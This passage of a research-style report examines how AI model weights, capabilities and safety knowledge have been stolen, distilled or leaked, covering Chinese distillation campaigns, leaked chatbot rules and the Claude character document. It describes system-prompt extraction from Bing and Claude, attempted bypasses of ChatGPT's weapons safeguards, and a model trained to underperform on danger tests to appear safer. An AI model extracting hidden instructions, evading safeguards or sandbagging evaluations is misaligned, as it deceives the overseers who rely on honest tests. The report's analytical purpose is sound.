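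Thieves can still steal large files. The same paper argues that compression makes weight theft easier, and the leaked Mistral model was a compressed copy. An employee on site could copy the weights to a portable drive instead of sending them over the network. Size probably makes theft slower and easier to detect, but no public case shows a thief giving up because a model was too big.

There is better evidence that the number of people who can copy the weights matters. Both LLaMA and miqu leaked after their developers gave copies to outsiders. Linwei Ding likewise copied documents his job allowed him to read. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and lets few employees copy them removes the opportunity the two leakers had. Both leaks fit this explanation, though two is a small sample.

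Tighter technical controls may help too. The hacker who read OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 reportedly did not reach the systems where the company keeps its models. According to Bengio and colleagues, some developers have promised to protect weights against criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, while others have made no public security commitments. They cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-funded attackers.

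Gekker and colleagues call protection against such attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security, and propose hardware to guard the weights. So strong controls are a more convincing explanation for why criminals haven't stolen a leading model than for why states haven't.

Some thieves may also have little need for stolen weights. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests. The Chinese developer Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, although it trails the top closed models overall, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A criminal who wants a model without safeguards can remove them from an open-weight one, but a government that wants the best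 model would still gain from stealing it. These motives are plausible, but nobody has documented a thief making that choice.

Other thefts may have gone unnoticed or undisclosed. Google was slow to notice Ding's copying. The people who leaked LLaMA and miqu posted them publicly, but a spy who wanted to use a model secretly would have every reason to keep quiet. These cases are not evidence that anyone has secretly taken the weights of a leading model.

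For now, the public depends largely on AI companies to discover and disclose thefts, because outsiders have little means of checking for them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that how developers build and safeguard their systems remains largely opaque to customers, investors and policymakers. They propose audits at four levels of assurance, with model theft among the risks auditors should examine. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

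At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (xAI's new name) for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their weights. Alper reported for Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few thefts of weights were known and that the companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Even full answers would cover only the attempts that the companies had noticed.

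## What do rivals obtain by training on a model's answers?

A company that cannot get a competitor's weights can still train its own model on the answers of the competitor's model, which is called distillation. US developers have accused Chinese companies of doing this on a very large scale, in violation of the developers' terms of service. The copying company gets some of the model's behaviour, mainly on the tasks it asked about, but not the weights, the source code or the data centre.

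### How distillation works

Toner (2026), in written testimony to the US Senate, cites the 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean that named the technique. They trained a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" model assigned to every possible answer. A teacher that sorts photographs might give a picture a 90 percent chance of showing a dog, 9 percent for a wolf and almost nothing for a car. From these probabilities, the student learns that dogs look more like wolves than like cars.

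Customers of Claude or ChatGPT normally see only the text of an answer, so they have to copy in a different way:

1. Choose the tasks. The developer of the student writes or collects thousands of questions that call for a skill its model lacks, such as repairing faulty programs.
2. Collect the answers. The teacher answers each question, perhaps several times, and may set out its reasoning.
3. Filter them. The developer throws away wrong or poor answers. This is easy for programming, where a computer can run the code and test it, and harder for legal advice.
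4. Train the student. The student learns to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word.

In the last step, training changes the student's weights to make the teacher's answer more probable. If the answer has n tokens, and the student gives them the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, training tries to reduce this sum:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.1, that token adds about 2.3 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the token adds only about 0.7. Training on many thousands of answers makes the student more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

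The stronger model can also grade the student's answers. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher scores them against a marking scheme, and the scores guide the student's reinforcement learning. The student may then find solutions the teacher never wrote, but it may also pick up the teacher's mistakes about what makes a good answer.

Distillation saves computing power because a developer pays once for a teacher model's answer to a hard question and can reuse it in training. A former Alibaba engineer described this advantage to Reuters, whose report Khaleej Times published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

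### What carries over to the student

The Stanford researchers who cheaply turned LLaMA into an assistant in 2023 used distillation, training it on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Later that year, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested models trained to imitate ChatGPT in this way. People who compared the answers often rated the imitation models as highly as ChatGPT, because the models had picked up its confident style. But the models' factual accuracy had barely improved. On one set of factual questions, training on a broad mixture of ChatGPT's answers did not help, but training on its answers to similar questions helped a great deal.

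In its 2025 paper on R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples generated with R1. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a US mathematics competition, against 79.8 percent for R1 itself. The same starting model solved only 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning and without R1's examples. DeepSeek owned R1, so it didn't need permission to use the examples.

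Both experiments suggest that a rival gains the most from distillation when it knows which skill it wants to copy and can collect many good examples of it. Its model may come close to the original on those tasks but remain much weaker on others. Reuters reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

The answers also reveal little about training methods. A worked solution shows how a model handles a problem, but not how its developer trained it to do so. A rival that trains on the answers also still needs chips. DeepSeek released its V4 model late because it first tried and failed to train the model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security. It then went back to Nvidia's chips.

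### OpenAI's letter to Congress

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and OpenAI investigated companies including DeepSeek, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

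On 12 February 2026 OpenAI made a more detailed accusation in a letter to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). It said that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect answers from US models for distillation, and that users of accounts linked to those employees had worked on ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. The passages quoted in a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper The News don't give the number of questions or accounts. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

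The letter also mentioned possible attempts to override ChatGPT's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute. This part of the accusation comes closest to safety knowledge. Someone might try to get past such safeguards to learn how they work, or just to obtain scientific answers that they block. FDD describes the attempts only as potential and doesn't give a purpose, so the case still counts as "capability".

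### Anthropic's count

Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of nearly 700 per account.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Functions targeted, according to Anthropic |
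|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers for reinforcement learning; "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents; coding and data analysis; agents that operate a computer; computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents; using and coordinating tools |

MiniMax accounted for almost four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three companies, for less than one percent. But the number of exchanges is only a rough measure of their value. A single exchange may be a short question or a long programming session, and DeepSeek used some of its exchanges to grade answers, which can improve a student model without giving it any text to imitate.

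According to Anthropic, MiniMax was still collecting Claude's answers to train an unreleased model when Anthropic released a new version of Claude. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to the new version. Copied answers evidently go out of date, so a company that relies on them must keep collecting new ones, which gives the developer of the copied model repeated chances to notice and cut off access.

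One function on Anthropic's list somewhat resembles safety training. DeepSeek had Claude write alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably did this to teach its own models to steer away from topics that China censors. Developers also use similar examples to teach models to decline dangerous requests. But DeepSeek apparently wanted material for political censorship, and Anthropic does not accuse it of collecting Claude's refusals or the rules behind them.

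Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from technical data attached to the requests, and that other firms confirmed some of the identifications. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic hasn't published the logs, so outsiders cannot check these matches. This report therefore grades the copying as "admitted by the victim" and the identity of the copiers, as of February, as "only alleged". Anthropic also had a political interest, because it supports US restrictions on chip exports to China and argued that distillation strengthens the case for them.

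### Do the copies lose the safeguards?

Anthropic warned that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A student model trained on a million programming answers that include no refusals will not learn from them to refuse a request for malicious software, though its developer can add safety training afterwards. Anthropic gives no test results for the three companies' models, so its warning is a reasonable prediction rather than a finding about them.

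The White House made a stronger claim in a memo of 23 April 2026 from Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Kratsios wrote that distillation campaigns let foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. But a company that trains only on a model's coding answers doesn't copy that model's safeguards, so it has none to strip. It may still be careless about adding its own, and its model could then be as dangerous as one whose safeguards were deliberately removed.

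Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling US models on an industrial scale. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes them as "cracking into" US networks, which is misleading, since distillation uses answers the model gives its customers. Kratsios conceded that the copies don't have the full capabilities of the originals, though they may seem comparable on selected tests and cost much less. He doubted that the copies would keep those abilities as US companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

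The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, in a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar.

### Six companies and the functions they wanted

The most detailed government accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September by the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The advisory raised the grade for the copiers' identity to "stated by a government".

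The table gives the functions the agencies list for each company. The entry for Z.AI comes from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*.

| Company | Period | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Legal work; rule-driven tasks; writing with step-by-step reasoning; agent functions; answering questions; coaching and assistance; "functional creation"; supervised fine-tuning; creative and occupational writing |
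| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Supervised fine-tuning; reinforcement learning; software engineering; mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Software engineering; customer-service dialogue; creating images and characters; combining reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and distillation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Step-by-step reasoning; reinforcement learning; supervised fine-tuning; software engineering |
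| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Coding; agent functions |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Step-by-step reasoning |

Supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers, as in the four steps above) and reinforcement learning are training methods, so they look out of place in a list of abilities. The agencies probably mean that the companies used US models to produce examples and scores for these kinds of training. The companies are unlikely to have learned how Anthropic or OpenAI does its own reinforcement learning, because a model's answers don't contain that information.

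The listed functions do not include refusal or any other safety behaviour. The advisory mentions safeguards as something the Chinese companies evaded, and the agencies recommend safety training as a defence because it makes a model harder to trick. On this evidence, the campaigns count as "capability", as do the three that Anthropic described.

MiniMax reportedly also used Claude Code for its own programming. That is unauthorised use of a product, and it counts as distillation only if MiniMax trained a model on the results.

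The agencies believe that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them. According to a summary by CyberScoop, a computer security news site, the agencies see distillation as a critical part of China's AI industrial policy, but the comparable passage in the advisory is about the six companies' own model development.

### Do the dates in the advisory add up?

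Some details of the advisory cannot be right as written. The agencies list 12 US models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Of the 12 models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the one listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were available when R1 came out. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

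Later versions explain part of this. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in late May 2025 and kept improving V3 until V3.2 came out in December. If "V3" covers the whole series, DeepSeek could have trained V3.2 on answers from both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But even the updated R1 came out before either of those models.

GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025, so they don't fit the period the agencies give. Either the copying went on for longer than the agencies state, or the list includes models that DeepSeek didn't use in that period.

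This matters most for the original R1, the model that alarmed US investors and politicians in January 2025. For that version, the list is evidence, at most, that DeepSeek used GPT-4 and its close relatives. It does not include o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that R1 competed with. DeepSeek may have used o1 anyway, but the advisory is not evidence that it did.

The agencies' lists for other companies have similar problems. The agencies name Gemini 3 Pro as a teacher of MiniMax's M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google didn't release Gemini 3 Pro until November. A later version, M2.1, could account for that. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had released for anyone to download and build on, so training on its answers would not take a secret. The list also has separate entries for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and "Nano Banana", although the second began as a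 nickname for the first.

These look like errors in compiling or editing a long list. They don't refute the main accusation, which agrees with what OpenAI and Anthropic had reported from their own systems. But the agencies published little of the evidence behind their lists, which is a reason to be cautious about any claim that a particular Chinese model learned from a particular American one.

### The Chinese replies

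China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation the next day. In the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, a spokesperson called it "baseless and without legal basis" and described distillation as a neutral method that companies use worldwide. The ministry also accused Washington of double standards, saying US companies distil Chinese models, and of using security agencies to protect private business. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies.

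The ministry defended distillation in general and did not discuss the accounts, models or dates in the accusations. Its point about double standards has some force, but Chinese developers publish many of their models under licences that let others build on them. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly permits distillation. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, and the ministry calls such geographical restrictions "unfair terms".

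DeepSeek's researchers had given a more specific answer in September 2025, in material published with their R1 paper in *Nature*. They wrote that web pages collected to train V3 contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from these indirectly. They denied deliberately including such answers in the last phase of V3's initial training. The denial may be true of the original V3, but it doesn't address the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic reported later. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee that DeepSeek had described using external data to improve R1. External data can come from many places, so that description is not an admission of distillation.

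### Is breaking the terms of service theft?

Anthropic accused the three companies of violating its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic alleged they had "violated corporate law", which goes further than Anthropic's wording. Breaking a contract can lead to a lawsuit for damages, but it is not in itself theft.

Trade-secret law permits reverse engineering, so a claim of theft would probably have to rest on the copier's use of false accounts. The copier could still reply that a model's answers aren't secret, because the developer sells them to the public. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal.

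US officials have made a similar distinction. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" when covert distillation campaigns "cross the line into IP theft". The same month, Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, according to a US official, but made no concrete commitments. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation in mid-November, the department pointed to earlier statements, including Bessent's. The US does not appear to have imposed the threatened sanctions by then.

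US developers have also trained on other people's work. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to an OpenAI announcement that Engadget cites. OpenAI has a long-running dispute with Musk, but an admission in court is better evidence than an accusation. The agencies list xAI's Grok among the models that Chinese companies copied, so some of what those companies took from Grok may have come from OpenAI.

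Authors make a related complaint about their books, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over copies it had downloaded from pirate libraries. These cases weaken US developers' moral position, but they don't affect whether the Chinese companies used false accounts.

### How much of a Chinese model came from American answers?

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale alone cannot establish it. DeepSeek says it used 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's initial training, and ten billion tokens of copied answers would be less than a thousandth of that. But a small number of well-chosen examples late in training can change a model greatly, as DeepSeek's experiment with R1 showed.

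The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation, which they do not estimate. DeepSeek's technical report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, so it is not the full cost of developing the model.

The Reuters report provides evidence independent of US companies' logs. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. They found that researchers used US models to answer questions and write code, companies built software to automate the work, and specialists prepared the results for training smaller models. Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. The documents show that distillation is widespread in China, but not how much it contributed to any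 leading model.

Just Security, a US law and policy journal, concludes that engineering alone did not produce China's apparent gains in efficiency. That is a safer claim than the agencies', because it allows for both copying and original work. Measuring how much of the gains came from copying would require training the same model with and without the American models' answers and comparing the results. Only the Chinese developers have the means to do this, and they have little reason to publish what they find.

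If US developers managed to stop the copying and Chinese progress then slowed, it might become clearer how much the copying had contributed. Help Net Security reports that the agencies advise US developers to check customers' identities more closely and to give suspected copiers less useful answers, while telling safety researchers about such changes so that the researchers' tests remain valid. Stricter controls may inconvenience honest customers, and Toner describes a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

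But the US government is cutting off computing power at the same time. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced US chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the US government and American developers as clamping down together. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If its next model is late, outsiders will struggle to tell whether Moonshot lacked answers from American models or the chips to train on them.

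## Has safety knowledge been leaked or stolen?

Safety knowledge has leaked from AI companies several times. Reporters have obtained companies' rules about what chatbots may say, users have got models to reveal the instructions they were given, and employees have described safety work they considered inadequate. In the confirmed cases, the people who obtained the material published at least part of it. None of the best-known lawsuits, criminal charges or government accusations alleges that a competitor or a foreign state took safety knowledge.

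### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. Staff and contractors used it to decide which answers to treat as acceptable when they built and trained Meta's chatbots.

The rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. A chatbot could also argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or make up a story about a living person if it added that the story was untrue. But chatbots could not give definitive medical, legal or financial advice, or encourage users to break the law. The document used sample pictures to mark the limits for violent images, which could show someone punching an adult but not death or gore.

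The document counts as safety knowledge because Meta used it to set limits on its models' behaviour, even though some of those limits were dangerously loose. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, so the grade is "admitted by the victim". After Reuters asked about the passages on flirting with children, the company removed them, and its spokesman Andy Stone called them erroneous. Meta declined to provide the revised rules.

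The public does not know who gave Reuters the document or why. Publication prompted Senator Josh Hawley (2025) to demand the next day, in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, that Meta preserve its records and hand documents to Congress. Meta later blocked its chatbots from discussing self-harm and romance with teenagers, The Decoder (2025) reported. Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham won a Pulitzer Prize for reporting on Meta's willingness to expose users to scams and manipulation by AI, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

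In *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) understood why Meta had kept the rules confidential but found it frustrating, because such documents are among the best descriptions of how a chatbot can be expected to behave. A competitor could also learn from them, but parents and regulators had more use for the information.

Fox News reported that Meta's contractor guidelines on child sexual exploitation also leaked. They set out which requests the chatbot had to reject, so they were closer to refusal training than to a general policy.

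### Instructions that users recovered from models

A developer usually starts every conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions for the model. The model reads these together with the user's question, so a persistent user can sometimes get it to repeat them. In February 2023 Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to reveal its instructions, which Microsoft confirmed were genuine. They included the chatbot's internal code name, Sydney, and a rule to keep the instructions confidential.

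Richard Weiss tried to extract the system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5 on its release day in November 2025. The model's answer included a section called "soul_overview", which described Claude's character and values. Language models often invent text when asked for their hidden instructions, but invented text would normally change between attempts. Weiss regenerated the answer ten times and got the same text each time, apart from one missing parenthesis (Willison, 2025, *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*).

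The text was about 14,000 tokens long. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that it came from a real document that Anthropic had used to train the model. She said the versions users extracted were not always completely accurate, but most were pretty faithful. Claude had evidently memorised the document during training, so a customer could recover much of it without breaking into Anthropic's systems.

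In the part of the document on security, Anthropic wanted Claude to be sceptical of automated messages that claimed special permissions, and to watch for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. The document also revealed that Anthropic trained Claude on a long description of the model's own character, a method few outsiders knew about. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* says the approach appeared to be unique in the industry. Anthropic used the method mainly to shape the model's values, so the case counts as "safety".

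Weiss posted the text on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk. Askell said that Anthropic already planned to release the full version. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company published a successor of more than 35,000 tokens in January 2026, less than two months later, under terms that let anyone reuse it. A competitor that copied Weiss's text therefore gained only a short head start.

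Developers publish a good deal of this material. Anthropic published the system prompt for Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the principles the company trains its models to follow. OpenAI says the public version may leave out some details. Those details could be worth stealing, especially if they describe exactly where a model's limits are.

### Guidelines for data workers

Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (July 2025) reported that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had left 83 pages of safety guidance for its contractors on Google Docs, where anyone with the link could read them. Surge took the document down after the magazine contacted the company.

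The guidance covered subjects such as medical advice, hate speech and violence. Small changes in the wording of a request could decide whether a chatbot should answer. It should refuse someone who asked how to break into an office building, but could give a general explanation to someone who asked how people break into office buildings. It could describe how manufacturers make guns but could not give instructions for making a 3D-printed one. Surge also told workers that most of its recent changes let chatbots do more, and told them to mark claims about AI taking over the world as unrelated to safety.

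Surge replied that the document was several years old and purely for internal research. Surge last updated it in July 2024, only a year before the article, but may have written the first version much earlier. Surge's customers included Google and OpenAI, and Futurism also mentions work on Claude, but no one has linked the guidance to a particular customer's model. It is therefore unclear whether any of a leading developer's own safety rules leaked.

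Surge's competitor Scale AI had made a similar mistake earlier in 2025. According to Inc., Scale AI began restricting access to its documents after Business Insider reported that outsiders could open them. In April, Business Insider's *Docs show how freelancers test AI by creating 'harmful' prompts* (2025) described instructions for red-teaming. Such instructions are safety knowledge, but they are less sensitive than red-teaming results, which would identify the prompts that worked.

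Another document from Surge, a spreadsheet, listed the websites that workers should use and avoid while they helped make Claude more "helpful, honest, and harmless", according to Business Insider's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*. The approved sites included Bloomberg and Harvard University, while the sites to avoid included The New York Times and Reddit. Anthropic said Surge had created the spreadsheet without its involvement. This document is harder to classify because one purpose of the training was to make the model harmless, but a list of sources for training data is mainly a capability asset.

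### The draft announcement of Claude Mythos

On 26 March 2026, Fortune told Anthropic that nearly 3,000 unpublished files from the company's website were open to the public. They included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, the model that Anthropic later restricted to about 40 companies. Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge had each found and reviewed the files, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*.

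Anthropic's website software made uploaded files public unless an employee changed a setting. Anthropic blamed human error and blocked public searches of the files. By the next day, the drafts had allegedly appeared elsewhere online in two versions that differed only in the model's name, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

In the draft, Anthropic described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It warned that models like this could find and exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond, and planned to give defenders access first. The case barely counts as "safety", because the draft contains a finding about a model's dangers, but Fortune did not report any test procedures or attack techniques in it. The same collection included plans for a retreat for European chief executives, which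 would count as "neither".

Anthropic had planned to publish an announcement anyway, so the mistake mainly made it lose control over the timing. Attackers learned a little early that Mythos would be worth trying to access. Five days after Fortune's report, Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code, which included some safety checks.

### What employees have disclosed

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects employees who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The protection does not cover disclosures to journalists, so an employee who goes to a newspaper may break a contract and face a lawsuit. The criminal offence of trade-secret theft is hard to apply in that case, because it requires an intention to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner.

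Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI shows how unclear the line between sharing safety work and leaking confidential information can be. The alleged leak was separate from the security memo he sent to the board. By his account, he had removed confidential information from a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, then shared it with outside researchers for comments. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities, in 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner said this date was already public, according to Zvi's *OpenAI #8*.

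OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, at the same time, also for alleged leaking. It was not clear what either man had leaked when Woo and Palazzolo reported the dismissals in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Both had worked on safety, but that doesn't establish that any safety knowledge left the company, and this case is "only alleged".

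Other disclosures concern how a company makes decisions. In July 2024 the Washington Post, citing people familiar with the work, reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week. In April 2026 the New Yorker argued that OpenAI had gradually abandoned its safety commitments. According to Tech Brew, the magazine drew on memos by former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who once worked on safety at OpenAI.

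Such accounts help the public judge whether a developer keeps its promises, but they would do little to help another company train a model to refuse dangerous requests. So most of this material counts as "neither", although it is about safety.

### Who obtains safety material?

The clearest cases have a good deal in common:

| Material | Who obtained it | How | Code | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
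| Bing's system prompt, 2023 | A student | Asked the chatbot | Mixed | Admitted by the victim |
| Surge AI's safety guidance, 2025 | Inc. | Public Google document | Safety | Admitted by the victim |
| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Reuters | Unnamed source | Safety | Admitted by the victim |
| Claude's character document, 2025 | A user | Asked the model | Safety | Admitted by the victim |
| Claude Mythos draft, 2026 | Fortune and two security researchers | Unsecured files | Safety | Admitted by the victim |

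Reporters, users and researchers obtained all five, and nobody is known to have broken into a developer's computers to get them. Competitors could read whatever became public, but so could everyone else. Some were curious about a new model, and others wanted to hold a company to account.

Competitors also acquire safety knowledge by hiring people. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, joined Anthropic in 2024. These moves may have transferred more safety knowledge between developers than any leak.

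### Has a competitor or a state stolen it?

Court cases over stolen secrets usually concern material other than safety knowledge. The charges against Linwei Ding cover AI infrastructure, and xAI accused Xuechen Li of taking source code. In September 2025, Scale AI sued Mercor and a former employee, Eugene Ling, over more than 100 documents on customer strategy and other proprietary information, according to Claims Journal (2025). Mercor said it was investigating and had no interest in Scale's secrets.

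Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns consumer hardware. According to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026), Apple alleges that OpenAI used former employees, job interviews and suppliers to learn about product designs, manufacturing methods and suppliers. One engineer allegedly found he could still open Apple's network storage after leaving for OpenAI, and downloaded dozens of files. No court has tested these claims. The information would count as "neither" because designs for consumer devices don't help anyone build a more powerful AI system.

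Lawyers who advise AI companies list similar secrets. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, names code, model architectures, training data, optimisation methods and deployment strategies as the secrets that set competitors apart. It doesn't mention safety material separately, though some training data teaches models to refuse requests.

The US government's advisory on distillation does not list refusing requests among the abilities that Chinese companies sought. On safety, OpenAI's letter about DeepSeek mentions only possible attempts to get past ChatGPT's safeguards.

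No public charge or lawsuit in these cases accuses anyone of taking refusal-training data, misuse filters, danger evaluations or red-team results. These are prominent cases, though, and a full search of court records and government statements might find an exception.

The breach at Mercor is the most likely exception. Kannegieter reports in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that people claiming to have Mercor's data allegedly offered it for $1 million to any number of buyers. If the offer was genuine, a competitor or state could have bought the data. Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so the price would have been low for a large collection of expert work. But Kannegieter notes that it isn't known how much of the leaked data came from that work and how much was information about the contractors.

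The security company Halborn (2026) claims, without giving a source, that the attackers took records of how Anthropic puts safety labels on a model's answers. It also implies that the breach could have given attackers the source code of Mythos, which the news reports do not support. A blogger, ajing (2026), describes tables in which Anthropic's projects sorted questions by subject, and suggests that some of the work served safety. The blogger infers this from the names and structure of the tables, so the theft of safety knowledge from Mercor remains "only alleged".

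The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 may also have reached safety material, but OpenAI was testing them itself.

### What an attacker would want

Leaked behaviour rules help an attacker only a little. Someone who read Surge's guidance would learn to ask how people break into buildings in general, but the chatbot would give only the general answer that the rules permit. Red-team results are far more useful to an attacker, because they record requests that produced dangerous answers the rules forbid. An attacker could immediately try the same requests on the original model or similar ones.

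Tests for dangerous abilities may also be sensitive. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon needs correct answers for comparison, and those answers may be dangerous. A developer who obtained the questions could also train a model to do badly on them, making it appear safer than it was.

Reuters reported in 2017, citing five former Microsoft employees, that hackers had broken into the company's internal database of unfixed flaws in its products in 2013. Microsoft could fix each flaw and send customers the fix. A red-team report, which lists a model's weaknesses, may stay useful to a thief for longer, because a model trained to refuse one dangerous request may still answer a slightly different version.

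## Do thieves prefer capability secrets, or are those the thefts we hear about?

Of 33 documented cases of theft, leaking or copying at AI companies, 15 involved only capability assets, six involved only safety knowledge, and three involved both. The other nine involved something else, such as a business plan, or material that nobody has described. Thieves may want capability assets more, but the same numbers could arise if employees copied whatever their jobs let them open, if developers published most of their safety knowledge anyway, or if thefts of capability assets were more likely to become public.

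### Counting the cases

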